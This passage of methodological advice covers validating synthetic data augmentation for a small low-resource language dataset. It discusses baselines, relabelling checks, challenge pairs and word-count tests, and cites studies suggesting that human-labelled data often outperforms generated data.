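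The grouped split, the copy baseline and repeated runs are worth keeping because they need no extra labels. Counting the variants in each class takes almost no effort. Relabelling 50 variants and writing 50 challenge pairs take some of the speakers' time, but they test directly for wrong labels and shortcuts.

Word counts are still useful for finding suspicious names and phrases, but the significance test has little power. If the dataset contains 1,000 different words and two equally common labels, a word must occur in at least 17 source examples, all with the same label, to pass a corrected 1% threshold. The team should read the list of one-sided words and test the most suspicious ones with challenge pairs. It can leave out the comparison across datasets and, for tasks with one input, the partial-input model.

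These checks can detect large problems but cannot confirm a gain of two or three points on 100 texts. Labelling more natural examples would improve both training and testing. In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, which covers 11 languages, Kamath and Vajjala (2025) found that a small amount of human-labelled data could work far better than a much larger amount of generated data. Pecher and colleagues found that generated examples could match human-labelled ones when data was extremely scarce, but adding more generated examples soon brought little further benefit. If the augmented model has no clear advantage over the copy baseline, the speakers' time is probably better spent labelling another 100 texts.
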